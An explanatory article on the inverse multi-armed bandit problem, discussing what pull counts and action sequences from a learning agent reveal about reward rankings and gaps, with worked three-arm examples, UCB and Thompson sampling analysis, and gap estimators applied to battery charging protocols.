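# What pull counts and choice frequencies reveal about rewards: rankings and cardinal values

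## What is observed and what is to be recovered

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed average. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent making the choices, called the learner, does not know the averages at the start. In each round, the learner pulls one arm, sees the reward, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next arm. Most research on bandits studies how the learner can collect as much reward as possible while still finding out which arm is best. In the inverse problem, an observer sees which arms the learner pulls but never sees the rewards, and wants to infer what the arms are worth.

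Take three arms, A, B and C, with mean rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, where every single reward lies between 0 and 1. The gap of an arm is the best arm's mean minus its own mean, so B has a gap of 0.2 and C a gap of 0.5. Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not pulling the best arm every time. In expectation it equals the sum, over the arms, of the gap times the expected number of pulls:

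E[regret] = Σ (gap of arm *i*) × E[pulls of arm *i*]

If a learner pulls A 900 times, B 80 times and C 20 times on average in 1,000 rounds, its expected regret is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5 = 26. A "low-regret" or "no-regret" learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It ends up pulling A nearly all the time.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the observer's task and calls it the "inverse bandit". A strategy uses past pulls and rewards to choose the next pull of a bandit, and the observer has to recover the reward parameters from the pulls alone. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an estimation problem. A procedure takes in the sequence of actions and returns an estimated mean for each arm, and it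 is judged by the expected absolute error for each arm. One of the paper's applications is battery research, where engineers can use bandit algorithms to search for charging protocols that make batteries last. They might be able to infer the lifetimes under all the protocols from the record of which ones the algorithm tried, without repeating an expensive experiment.

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced AI researchers to inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is optimising. Guo and colleagues recount that he asked whether this could be done "by observation during, rather than after, learning". The timing matters because, once learning is over, the learner in the example pulls only A, which fits means of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 just as well as the true ones. A learner that is still exploring has to decide how long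 to keep pulling B and C, and the point at which it stops pulling an arm may indicate how bad that arm is.

Much of the later work on inverse reinforcement learning nevertheless assumed an agent that already acts more or less optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, returns to the agent that is still learning, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before finding out that he likes thrillers. The paper shows that in bandits, an observer who knows only that the learner is no-regret has no general guarantee of recovering anything beyond the best action. Recovering more requires a more specific account of how the learner behaves, and also depends on what kind of record the observer has.

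### Four kinds of data

The least informative record is the pull count, the number of times the learner chose each arm, here 900, 80 and 20. It omits the order of the choices. A learner that tried C twenty times in the first sixty rounds and never again has the same count for C as one that returned to it every fiftieth round until the end. An observer can tell them apart with the action sequence, which records the arm pulled in each round. Guo and colleagues give their estimators this sequence because, for the learners they study, the timing of an arm's last pulls helps to estimate its gap.

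Many learners choose at random, but neither record contains the probability with which the learner made each choice. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws one plausible mean for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In round 40 such a learner may have had a 30% chance of pulling B. The observer sees only that it pulled B, which could also have happened if the chance were 3% or 97%. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, work with these round-by-round choice probabilities and state that a single action does not identify them. The observer therefore needs something more, such as a model of how the probabilities drift from round to round, or a learner that updates its beliefs only between batches of pulls, so that the frequencies within a batch estimate a fixed probability.

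Choice probabilities also reflect the learner's current beliefs rather than the true means. After two unlucky pulls of B, the learner may rate B below C, and its next choice will follow that mistaken belief. Petriconi and colleagues therefore try to recover the learner's beliefs. They argue that, without further information, these are the only reward-related quantities one can recover from the actions of a learner that is still learning.

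An informed chooser, unlike a learner, already knows how much it values each option, but it chooses with some noise. It might take A on 60 occasions out of 100, B on 30 and C on 10. If the occasions are alike and independent, these choice frequencies estimate three fixed probabilities. A learner could produce the same frequencies, but they would be averages over probabilities that changed as it learned. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction between a noisy but informed person, whose pulls are independent draws from one distribution, and a learning person, whose pulls are not.

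They also show that a robot can do badly by confusing the two. In their set-up, the robot sees which arm a person wants and then decides which arm to pull. If the person is informed and picks the best arm more often than any other, a robot that always pulls the person's most frequent choice has finite expected regret, however long the game lasts. If the person instead picks the arm with the best average reward so far, then in some bandits the same robot and the person have a positive probability of settling permanently on the inferior arm.

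### Identification and estimation

An observer may fail to recover the rewards for two reasons. The record may be too short, so that its frequencies are off by chance, which a longer record would fix. Or two different sets of rewards may lead to exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of data will help. Econometricians call this second problem the identification problem. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the observed data. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures.

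The definition applies to parts and functions of the unknowns as well as to the whole set, so one can identify the gap between two means without identifying the means themselves. Dufour and Hsiao give the example of a normally distributed variable whose mean is the difference between two unknown numbers. With enough data one can learn the difference, but infinitely many pairs of numbers have that difference, and only outside information can pick out the right pair. Similarly, in the three-arm example, an observer who knows only that A's mean exceeds B's by 0.2 cannot tell whether the means are 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.3. If the observer also knew that B's mean is three quarters of A's, the means would have to be 0.8 and 0.6.

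In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) describes identification as the question of what one could learn from unlimited amounts of the kind of data one has. Identification comes before estimation because an unidentified quantity has no consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true value as the data grow. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) stresses that even an identified parameter may not be precisely estimable at realistic sample sizes. In its recovery study, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty cut the error for one identified parameter by about 27%, but another identified parameter remained hard to estimate precisely.

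What is identified depends on the model as much as on the data, and Lewbel insists that even a pure experiment needs a model in this sense. Suppose that the arms pay either 0 or 1, and that the observer knows the learner follows "win-stay-lose-shift", which repeats the last arm after a 1 and switches to another arm at random after a 0. As Chan and colleagues note, each choice then encodes the previous reward perfectly. The share of A-pulls followed by another A-pull tends to A's mean reward, 0.8, and the corresponding shares for B and C tend to 0.6 and 0.3, so the action sequence identifies the mean rewards themselves.

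Suppose the learner instead uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. It pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks as the learner pulls that arm more often. If every reward were 0.1 higher, every average would rise by 0.1, and the bonuses would stay the same because they depend only on the pull counts. The same arm would have the highest sum in every round, so the learner would make the same choices in the same order. An observer who sees only those choices cannot tell whether the best arm pays 0.8 or 0.9 on average, no matter how many rounds they watch.

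### From the best arm to absolute levels

The observer can apply the same test to any quantity they might want to recover, by changing the rewards in a certain way and checking whether the quantity changes. An ordinal quantity depends only on the order of the values, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of them. A cardinal quantity depends on their magnitudes. The word "cardinal" is ambiguous because it can refer to ratios of gaps, gaps in a stated unit or absolute levels, and recovering each of these requires a different amount of information.

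| Quantity recovered | Changes that leave it alone | Example applied to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | Any change that keeps the same arm on top | 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 | A is best; B and C have traded places |
| Full ranking | Any strictly increasing transformation | Squaring: 0.64, 0.36, 0.09 | A over B over C; the gaps are now 0.28 and 0.55 |
| Ratios of gaps | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Halving and adding 0.1: 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 | C's gap is still 2.5 times B's; the gaps are now 0.1 and 0.25 |
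| Gaps | Adding a constant | Adding 0.1: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | Gaps of 0.2 and 0.5; the levels have moved |
| Absolute levels | None | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | Everything |

Ratios of gaps are informative only when there are at least three arms. With two arms there is only one gap, so an observer who does not know the scale can recover only the ranking. Ratios of gaps are also easily confused with ratios of levels, which require knowing the levels themselves. For example, "A is a third better than B" is true when the values are 0.8 and 0.6, but adding 0.1 to both makes it false, although the gap is unchanged.

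Guo and colleagues write that estimating rewards is much harder than ranking the arms, which one can do by ordering them by pull count but which "does not produce cardinal reward values". They are right about cardinal values, but counts can put the arms in the wrong order for some learners and in some runs. An observer can turn pull counts into gaps between rewards only with a rule that connects the two. For example, counts of 900, 80 and 20 might come from a learner facing mean rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, or from a somewhat different learner facing means of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09.

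Guo and colleagues aim for the bottom row, but their procedures need the mean reward of the best arm as an input, though not which arm that is. They hold that, as in the UCB example, any natural learner behaves the same when all expected rewards shift by the same constant, so no procedure could find the level of the rewards from the actions. If the best arm's mean is 0.8 and the estimated gaps to two other arms are 0.2 and 0.5, subtraction gives estimated means of 0.6 and 0.3 for those arms. Only the gaps are estimated from the learner's behaviour, and Guo and colleagues say that one can drop the assumption that the best mean is known and estimate the gaps instead.

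The argument is exact for UCB, but "any natural learner" is somewhat too strong. Win-stay-lose-shift violates the invariance, although it is not a low-regret learner because it keeps pulling inferior arms in a fixed share of rounds. A Thompson sampler whose initial reward estimates are about 0.5 can also violate it. When all the rewards rise, its estimates rise for well-tried arms but stay close to 0.5 for barely tried ones.

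Other authors deal with the shift differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards over all actions in advance when they aim to recover full reward functions. Petriconi and colleagues measure every belief relative to the arm that the learner pulled most often, and make no claim about levels. The scale can also be unknown. Guo and colleagues note that if the observer knows the form of a UCB rule but not the constants in its bonus, the estimated gaps are right only up to a common factor. The observer can still say that C is 2.5 times as far below the best arm as B is.

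### Why magnitudes matter

Someone who only has to pick one arm needs to know only that A is best, but the ranking is not always enough to choose between an arm and a gamble. Suppose the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, and the aim is the highest average reward. With the true means, B is better, at 0.6 against 0.55 for the coin toss. With the squared values from the table, the coin toss is better, at 0.365 against 0.36, even though the arms are ranked the same way. Ratios of gaps are enough to settle this choice. Deciding whether to pay a fee of 0.3 to exchange B for A requires the size of the gap between them, in the same unit as the fee. Deciding whether to play at all, when staying out brings a sure 0.7, requires the level of the best arm, because A is worth playing at 0.8 but would not be at 0.6, even if every gap were the same.

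For a related reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to recover more than the best action, which they suspect "might not be very useful in practice". An observer may want to use the inferred rewards in a different environment from the learner's. If A is unavailable there, knowing that A was best does not help the observer choose between B and C.

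## Ranking arms by how often they were pulled

Guo and colleagues suggest ordering the arms by pull count. This usually gives the right ranking under UCB, but for reasons that do not apply to every learner.

### Why UCB pulls better arms more often

Suppose that the learner plays the three-arm example for T = 10,000 rounds and gives each arm a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm so far and log is the natural logarithm. It soon pulls A so often that A's bonus is close to zero, which leaves A's score near its mean of 0.8. B's score is 0.6 plus B's bonus. The learner keeps returning to B for as long as the bonus covers the gap of 0.2, and it drops B when

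√(2 log T / n) = 0.2, which gives n = 2 log T / 0.2²

The same reasoning applies to C, which has a gap of 0.5. An inferior arm's count therefore grows roughly as log T divided by the squared gap, so the inferior arm with the smaller gap gets more pulls.

This formula gives 461 pulls for B and 74 for C. Both figures are too high, because after 10,000 rounds A's own bonus has not quite vanished. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, work out the counts for a learner whose averages contain no noise. Each pull lowers the score of the arm with the highest score, so the scores stay level with one another. At the end,

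0.8 + bonus of A = 0.6 + bonus of B = 0.3 + bonus of C

and the three counts add up to 10,000. The solution is about 9,628 pulls for A, 310 for B and 62 for C, with bonuses of 0.044, 0.244 and 0.544.

Han and colleagues prove that with normally distributed noise, the real counts stay close to these noise-free values when T is large. They also simulated two arms over 3,000 rounds, and the average counts from 1,000 runs closely matched the prediction. They show that the simpler formula predicts regret accurately only when the gaps are well above σ√(K log T / T), where K is the number of arms and σ is the reward standard deviation that the bonus is designed for. In the example, σ is 1 and this threshold is about 0.05. B's gap is four times as large, and the formula still overestimates B's count by half, although it ranks the arms correctly.

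Thompson sampling leads to the same ranking. In *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2022) study a version designed for normally distributed rewards. After j pulls of an inferior arm, the chance that the learner picks that arm in a given round is very roughly exp(−j × gap² / 2) when σ is 1. After 100 pulls of each arm, this chance is about 14% for B and four in a million for C. The waits between pulls of an inferior arm grow exponentially, so its count grows only as the logarithm of T. Fan and Glynn prove that the count approaches 2σ² log T / gap² under both UCB and Thompson sampling. Here σ is the value in the learner's design, not the arm's actual standard deviation. The ranking depends on σ being the same for every arm.

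### Learners whose counts do not rank the arms

The table compares UCB with four other learners in the same 10,000 rounds. The counts are expected or noise-free approximations, except in the last row, which shows one possible run.

| Learner | A | B | C | What the order shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 9,628 | 310 | 62 | The full ranking |
| Explore-then-commit | 9,690 | 155 | 155 | The winner only |
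| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.1 | 9,333 | 333 | 333 | The best arm, with B and C nearly tied |
| UCB that knows each arm's variance | 9,977 | 5 | 18 | The best arm, with B and C reversed |
| Greedy, after bad luck | 1 | 1 | 9,998 | The wrong winner |

An explore-then-commit learner pulls arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. If it explores for 465 rounds, close to T^(2/3), each arm gets about 155 random pulls and the winner gets the other 9,535 rounds. The rewards from the losing arms, B and C, don't affect how often the learner pulled them, so any difference between their counts is chance. Guo and colleagues use this learner to show that low regret is not enough for estimating rewards. It is also a counterexample to their remark that pull counts solve the ranking problem.

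The observer also can't tell from the learner's performance whether its pull counts rank the arms. Its expected regret is about 109, compared with 93 for UCB, so the two learners earn almost the same reward even though only UCB's counts give a ranking.

Epsilon-greedy pulls the arm with the best average so far, except that with probability epsilon it picks an arm at random. Chan and colleagues set epsilon at 0.1 because that value performed best in a search. Over 10,000 rounds, that gives about 1,000 random pulls, or 333 per arm. B also gets some greedy pulls early on, when its average happens to be above A's, so the counts contain a little information about the order of B and C. But the random pulls alone make the difference between B's and C's counts vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 26, which can easily hide the effect of those early pulls.

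A purely greedy learner never explores at random, so it may settle on the wrong arm for good. Suppose each arm gives a reward of either 0 or 1 and the learner first tries each arm once. If A gives 0 and another arm gives 1, A's average stays at 0, while the other arm's average can fall but never reaches 0, so the learner never pulls A again. This happens with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7), or about 14%. In 2.4% of runs, A and B both give 0 and C gives 1, and the learner then pulls C in every remaining round.

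### When the most-pulled arm is a safe guess

Pull counts can reliably identify the best arm even when they do not rank the others correctly. Chan and colleagues prove four propositions about this in a setting where a robot acts on a person's requests.

Proposition 1 puts a figure on the finite regret of a robot that copies the most frequent request of an informed person, whose requests are independent draws. If f is the probability of requesting an arm, the robot's expected regret is at most

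Σ (gap of arm *i*) / (√f of best arm − √f of arm *i*)²

For request probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in the three-arm example, the bound is about 6.3. It is finite because the risk of error falls exponentially with the number of requests. After 100 requests, the chance that B's tally has reached A's is below 0.6%.

Proposition 3 drops the independence assumption. If the person's most frequent request converges to the best arm, the average regret of a robot that follows it shrinks to zero. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from assuming this convergence. An observer who does not know whether the most-pulled arm is the best one cannot check the convergence assumption from the counts.

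A person who is still learning can satisfy the weaker condition of most often requesting the arm with the best average so far. Proposition 2 shows that the robot can then succeed if it also explores on the person's behalf. It keeps pulling every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the most-requested arm. The person's averages converge to the true means, so the arm they request most eventually becomes the best one. An observer who only watches cannot make these extra pulls.

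Proposition 4 shows what can happen without them. Chan and colleagues consider two arms, one with an average reward the person already knows and one with an average the person has to learn. Let the known arm be worth 0.6, and let the unknown arm pay 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A greedy person tries the unknown arm first and, with probability 0.2, gets 0. The person's estimate for that arm is now 0, so they request the known arm next. If ties go to the latest request, the robot pulls the known arm. That pull teaches the person nothing about the other arm, so they keep making the same request, and the pair loses an average of 0.2 per round. After 10,000 rounds, a single unlucky reward has led to a tally of 9,999 to 1 in favour of the worse arm, which could easily be mistaken for overwhelming evidence that it is better.

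### Unequal variances and the lower bounds on pulls

Greedy learners and epsilon-greedy learners with a fixed epsilon do not have low regret, and explore-then-commit has higher regret in the long run than UCB. Even a very good learner can rank the arms incorrectly, as the reversed row in the table shows.

Suppose the learner knows the standard deviation of each arm's rewards and multiplies the arm's bonus by it. The count then grows as 2σ² log T / gap², with a different σ for each arm. If B's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and C's have one of 0.5, this gives 4.6 pulls for B and 18.4 for C, so the worse arm gets four times as many pulls as the better one. The learner needs only a few pulls to tell that B is worse than A because B's rewards barely vary, but it needs more for C, whose rewards vary much more.

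No learner that performs well across the board can avoid this pattern entirely. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on the number of pulls for any learner whose expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, on every bandit of a given class. In the long run, such a learner must on average pull each inferior arm at least about

log T / KL(arm *i*, best arm)

times. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one reward from arm *i* provides, on average, that the arm is not as good as the best one. A learner that pulled B less often could not rule out that B is slightly better than A, and in a bandit where B really was better it would abandon B too often. For normal rewards with a common standard deviation, the divergence is gap² / 2σ², which brings back the expression for UCB's counts. For arms that pay 0 or 1 with means of 0.8, 0.6 and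 0.3, the minimum after 10,000 rounds is about 88 pulls for B and 16 for C.

Burnetas and Katehakis extended the bound in 1996 to arms whose distributions have several unknown parameters. They replaced the divergence with the smallest divergence between the arm's distribution and any distribution in the model whose mean exceeds the best arm's. For normal rewards with unknown and unequal variances, that smallest divergence is ½ log(1 + gap² / σ²). With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, B needs at least about 11 pulls and C at least about 27, so the reversal occurs even if the learner doesn't know the variances in advance. *Optimal UCB Adjustments for Large Arm Sizes* (2019) also proves a logarithmic lower bound on regret for normal rewards of this kind.

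If an arm's mean determines its whole distribution, as it does when rewards are 0 or 1, the minimum counts are in the same order as the means, and a learner close to the minimum ranks the arms correctly in the long run. If variances differ between arms, the minimum counts can be in the wrong order, and a learner that makes only the minimum number of pulls will then rank a better arm below a worse one however long it runs.

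The bounds never justify a ranking by themselves, because they set no maximum for the counts. Epsilon-greedy makes far more pulls than the minimum, for reasons unrelated to the gaps. The bounds also apply only to averages over runs, so the counts in a single record can fall well below the minimum. Han and colleagues show that with a much smaller UCB bonus, regret in a typical run grows at a rate close to log log T, while rare and very bad runs keep the average at log T or more.

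Many practical rules have to estimate the variances, and they add a safeguard in case an early estimate is too low. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule whose bonus is the larger of two terms, one proportional to the estimated standard deviation and one equal to a multiple of log T / n. If the multiple is 2, the second term determines both counts in the three-arm example. B gets roughly 92 pulls and C roughly 37, which is the right order. With gaps of 0.05 and 0.08 instead, the counts are about 370 and 720, and the order is wrong again. The guarantee for UCB-V, an older rule of this type, has a similar pair of terms. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) restates it as an expected count of at most a constant times (σ² / gap² + 1 / gap) log T.

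Variance can even cause the best arm to be pulled less often than a worse one. Fan and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of a million rounds each with two nearly equal arms. The better arm had a mean of about 0.501 and hardly varied, while the other paid 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Their equation for the noise-free counts gives the better arm only about 260,000 of the million pulls. In the simulations, its count varied widely between runs, whereas under ordinary UCB it stayed close to a fixed value. They prove that this instability arises only in a narrow range of gaps and variances, and never when both arms pay 0 or 1.

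### Checking a ranking

An observer who has only the counts cannot tell these learners apart. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the learner's code, the design of the experiment or the action sequence.

1. Find out whether the chooser was learning at all. The frequencies of an informed chooser rank its options under different conditions.
2. Establish that rewards affected how often the learner came back to inferior arms. The action sequence can help with this. An explore-then-commit learner abandons B and C at the same moment, an epsilon-greedy learner keeps pulling both at the same steady rate, and a UCB learner returns to each at longer and longer intervals.
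3. Check that the learner treated the arms alike, with the same form of bonus or the same initial beliefs. If it adjusted for variance, rank the arms by count only if their variances are similar or the rewards are all 0 or 1.
4. Give no rank to an arm that the learner tried once or twice and then dropped, unless its rule guarantees that it would have come back to a good arm.
5. Put an error bar on the difference between the counts.

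For the last step, Fan and Glynn provide a central limit theorem. Under UCB or Thompson sampling, an inferior arm's count is approximately normal in the long run, with a standard deviation of 2σs√(2 log T) / gap², where s is the actual standard deviation of the arm's rewards. The observer does not know the gap, but it cancels when one divides by the expected count:

standard deviation of count ≈ count × (s / σ) × √(2 / log T)

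Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With σ equal to 1 and T equal to 10,000, the error is at most about 23% of the count, or 72 pulls for B and 15 for C. The counts of different inferior arms are nearly independent in the long run, so the standard deviation of their difference is at most about √(72² + 15²), or 74. The observed difference of 248 is more than three times that, so the order of B and C is fairly secure.

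Counts of 310 and 250 would not reliably show which of two inferior arms is better. In a run of this length, one needs about twice as many pulls as the other before the difference exceeds two standard deviations. A longer run helps very little, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of log T. After 100 million rounds, it would still be about 16%.

When a second arm is nearly as good as the best one, ranking the two needs a separate calculation, because each extra pull of one is a pull the other does not get. *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025) derives a normal approximation for two arms, in which errors in the learner's averages move the counts away from their noise-free values. For a gap in mean reward of 0.01 and reward standard deviations of 0.5, the noise-free counts after 10,000 rounds are about 5,810 and 4,190. The difference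 of 1,620 has a standard deviation of about 1,590, so the better arm would be pulled less often than the other in roughly 15% of runs.

These error bars describe typical runs. In Fan and Glynn's simulations, the approximation predicted the mean and spread of regret well for UCB but less well for Thompson sampling, even after 50,000 rounds. The counts were also skewed towards high values. If the learner badly underestimates the best arm early on, it can give an inferior arm a large share of the pulls. The probability of a very large regret falls only as a power of its size, much more slowly than under a normal distribution.

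An observer with several independent runs can directly measure how much pull counts vary between them. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) defines a learner's "allocation variability" as the largest standard deviation of any arm's pull count across runs. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that learners with similar regret can divide their pulls very differently from one run to the next, so allocation variability cannot be inferred from performance.

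## Recovering gaps when the learning rule is known

A learner stops pulling an arm when the arm's average reward has fallen far enough below the best arm's. An observer who knows the learner's rule can calculate how far that is, and so estimate the gap from when the learner stops. Guo and colleagues do this for successive elimination and UCB. In both cases, the observer knows the action sequence, the length of the run, and the exact size of the learner's bonus, which they call the confidence width.

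### Successive elimination

A successive-elimination learner pulls every remaining arm once per cycle, so after n cycles all the remaining arms have n pulls and the same width, √(2 log T / n). The learner drops an arm for good when its average is at least two widths below the highest average. The estimate of that arm's gap is twice the width at that moment.

In the three-arm example with T = 10,000, a learner whose averages contained no noise would drop C after about 295 cycles and B after about 1,842. The widths at those points are 0.25 and 0.1, and doubling them gives the true gaps of 0.5 and 0.2.

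The method also works with noisy averages, because the distance between two averages can change only slightly in one cycle. Suppose the learner drops B in cycle 1,842. B survived the previous cycle, so its average was then less than 0.20006 below the highest one, and in cycle 1,842 it was at least 0.20000 below. One cycle adds one reward between 0 and 1 to each average, which changes the distance between them by at most about 0.001. The distance at the drop is therefore within about 0.001 of the estimate.

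The observer now knows almost exactly how far apart the learner's averages were, without seeing any rewards. Most of the remaining error arises because the averages differ from the true means by chance. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the difference between A's and B's averages after 1,842 pulls each has a standard deviation of about 0.015.

### UCB

A UCB learner never drops an arm for good, so Guo and colleagues look for the last switch back to the best arm. They take the most-pulled arm as the best one, here A. For B, they find the last pull of B that a later pull of A follows. Since the learner always pulls the arm with the highest score, the two pulls give two inequalities:

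At the pull of B: average of B + width of B ≥ average of A + width of A

At the next pull of A: average of A + width of A ≥ average of B + width of B

The first inequality means that A's average leads B's by at most the width of B minus the width of A. The second means that, after the extra pull of B, the lead is at least the new difference in widths. Between the two moments the learner collects one reward from B and none from A, so A's average and width don't change. If B has about 310 pulls, its width shrinks by about 0.0004 and its average moves by at most about 0.003. The difference in widths therefore almost equals A's lead, and Guo and colleagues use it as their estimate of the gap.

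The noise-free counts in the three-arm example were 9,628 for A, 310 for B and 62 for C, with widths of 0.044, 0.244 and 0.544. The estimated gaps are

B: 0.244 − 0.044 = 0.2

C: 0.544 − 0.044 = 0.5

These are the widths at the end of the run, while the estimator uses the widths at the last switch. The two sets of widths are close because, near the end, the learner still returns to B about once every 170 rounds and to C about once every 1,900.

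A's width matters here, unlike in successive elimination, where the two arms always have equal widths. It also makes the proof harder. If A had only a few pulls by the time of the last switch, its average could be far from its true mean, and the estimate would be wrong by the same amount. Guo and colleagues prove that A is unlikely to have so few pulls, and they believe their lower bound on the best arm's pulls at that point is the first of its kind.

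### How accurate the estimates can be

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. It applies to arms that pay 0 or 1 and have means between 1/4 and 3/4. For every such bandit and every inferior arm, there is a second bandit that differs only in the mean of that arm, and any estimator has an expected error in at least one of the two bandits of at least

(1/16) × min(1, 1 / √E[pulls of the arm])

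Lowering every mean in the three-arm example by 0.05, to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25, makes it fit these conditions and doesn't change how a UCB learner behaves. With 310 expected pulls of B, the proof compares this bandit with one in which B's mean is about 0.017 lower. The average of 310 rewards has a standard error of about 0.028, so even someone who had seen all of B's rewards would often confuse the two bandits. The bound is about 0.004 for B and 0.008 for C. It holds for every learner, whether or not the observer sees the rewards.

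For their own two estimators, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most a constant times

√( log(E[pulls of the arm] × √K) / E[pulls of the arm] )

where K is the number of arms. Apart from the constant, whose value they do not give, this exceeds the lower bound's rate only by the square root of a logarithm, which is about 2.5 for B. An observer who sees only actions can therefore do nearly as well as one who sees rewards. The guarantee requires a run long enough for the best arm to be clearly the most-pulled one. In the three-arm example, their condition requires at least about 18,200 rounds, so a run of 10,000 falls short of it.

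Bad arms are harder to measure because the learner pulls them less. The standard error of an average is at most 0.5/√310, or 0.028, for B and 0.5/√62, or 0.064, for C. As a share of the gap, however, the errors are similar, at 14% for B and 13% for C. The learner pulls C less because C's gap is larger, so the absolute error grows with the gap.

Precision also improves very slowly, because the number of pulls of B grows only with the logarithm of T. Halving B's error takes four times as many pulls of B, or about 1,240, and an ordinary UCB learner needs about 60 billion rounds to make them. The estimator is consistent, but a longer run is not a practical way to make it more precise.

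Gaps can be recovered much sooner from a learner that explores more. Guo and colleagues study learners with the larger width √(2(T^α − 1) / (αn)), where α is between 0 and 1 and regret grows at most as T^α. As α approaches 0, this width becomes the usual √(2 log T / n). With α = 0.25 and T = 10,000, the noise-free counts rise to about 857 for B and 207 for C. The standard error for B falls by 40%, but regret roughly triples, from 93 to 275.

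With two arms, this trade-off has a simple form. All the regret comes from the one inferior arm, so its expected pulls equal regret divided by the gap, and an error of order 1/√pulls becomes

error ≈ √(gap / expected regret)

up to constants and logarithms. Halving the error takes four times the regret. With more arms, total regret no longer determines the accuracy for a particular arm, because the same regret can come from many pulls of a slightly worse arm or a few pulls of a much worse one.

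### Simulations and the battery test

To test the predicted trade-off, Guo and colleagues simulated two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5 and normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. They ran the UCB learner 100 times at each setting, with α at 0.15 or 0.25 and between 500 and 5,000 rounds. If the error is proportional to one over the square root of regret, squared error plotted against regret on logarithmic axes should form a line with a slope of −1. The fitted slopes were very close to −1, and the results for the two values of α fell on the same line. Most of the runs were shorter than the theorem requires, so the estimator seems to work on shorter runs than the guarantee covers. Successive elimination gave similar results in 250 runs.

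With four arms at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the errors were largest for the arms with the largest gaps, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, using data on the role of 12,979 fruit-fly genes in influenza replication, the error for one gene changed little as the number of arms rose from 100 to 400. This fits the upper bound, in which the number of arms appears only inside the logarithm.

The battery test uses a dataset of 224 charging protocols. Each protocol is an arm, and its reward is the number of charging cycles the battery lasts. Guo and colleagues fitted normal distributions to laboratory measurements and physical simulations, then ran a UCB learner on rewards drawn from those distributions. In the high-temperature condition, mean lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. The researchers picked 20 protocols spread across this range and repeated the search 250 times. The estimated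 lifetimes became more accurate as the search went on. For one protocol with a similar lifetime at low and high temperatures, the error was smaller at low temperatures, where lifetimes ranged only from 901 to 962 cycles and the protocol's gap was therefore smaller.

This supports the idea of recovering lifetimes without repeating the experiment, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the learner, so the observer knew its bonus exactly, including an adjustment for the variance of the lifetimes. The observer also knew the best protocol's mean lifetime. Records from a real laboratory would include this information only if the engineers had kept the search program and its settings.

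### Using only the final counts

Guo and colleagues considered a simpler estimator that ignores the order of the actions:

estimated gap = C₀ × √(log T / pulls of the arm)

This estimator uses the same constant C₀ for every inferior arm. The observer would not need to know the learner's algorithm, only that its pull counts grow as log T divided by the squared gap. Guo and colleagues reject the estimator because its error does not shrink as T grows, and they conclude that recovering the gaps requires the round-by-round structure of the learner's behaviour.

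The objection is right if C₀ is a guess. Under UCB with the usual width, an inferior arm's count approaches 2 log T / gap², so the estimate approaches C₀/√2 times the true gap. With C₀ = 1, the estimates tend to 0.14 for B and 0.35 for C, and a longer run does not correct them. The objection also holds for a learner that adjusts its bonus to each arm's variance, because no single constant is then right for all the arms.

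An observer who knows the width also knows C₀. For UCB, C₀ is √2, and the estimates tend to the true gaps. Guo and colleagues assume this knowledge in their estimators, and their estimator for successive elimination is a special case of the count-only estimator they reject. A dropped arm gets no more pulls, so its final count equals its count at the drop. Their gap estimate, twice the width at the drop, is therefore 2√2 × √(log T / pulls). This is the count-only formula with C₀ = 2√2, and Guo and colleagues prove that it is consistent.

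For UCB, one can improve the formula by subtracting the best arm's width. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, prove that when the bonus is √(2 log T / n), the ratio of each arm's final count to

(1/√N + gap/√(2 log T))⁻²

tends to 1 as the run gets longer, where N is the noise-free count of the best arm. Rearranging this gives the same relation as before, now with final counts:

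gap ≈ √(2 log T / pulls of the arm) − √(2 log T / pulls of the best arm)

Khamaru and Zhang wanted to show that someone who sees the rewards can use ordinary confidence intervals even though the learner chose which data to collect. Their theorem also means that an observer who knows the bonus can recover the gaps from the counts alone. Without subtracting A's width, the observer's estimates after 10,000 rounds would be 0.244 and 0.544, both too high by 0.044.

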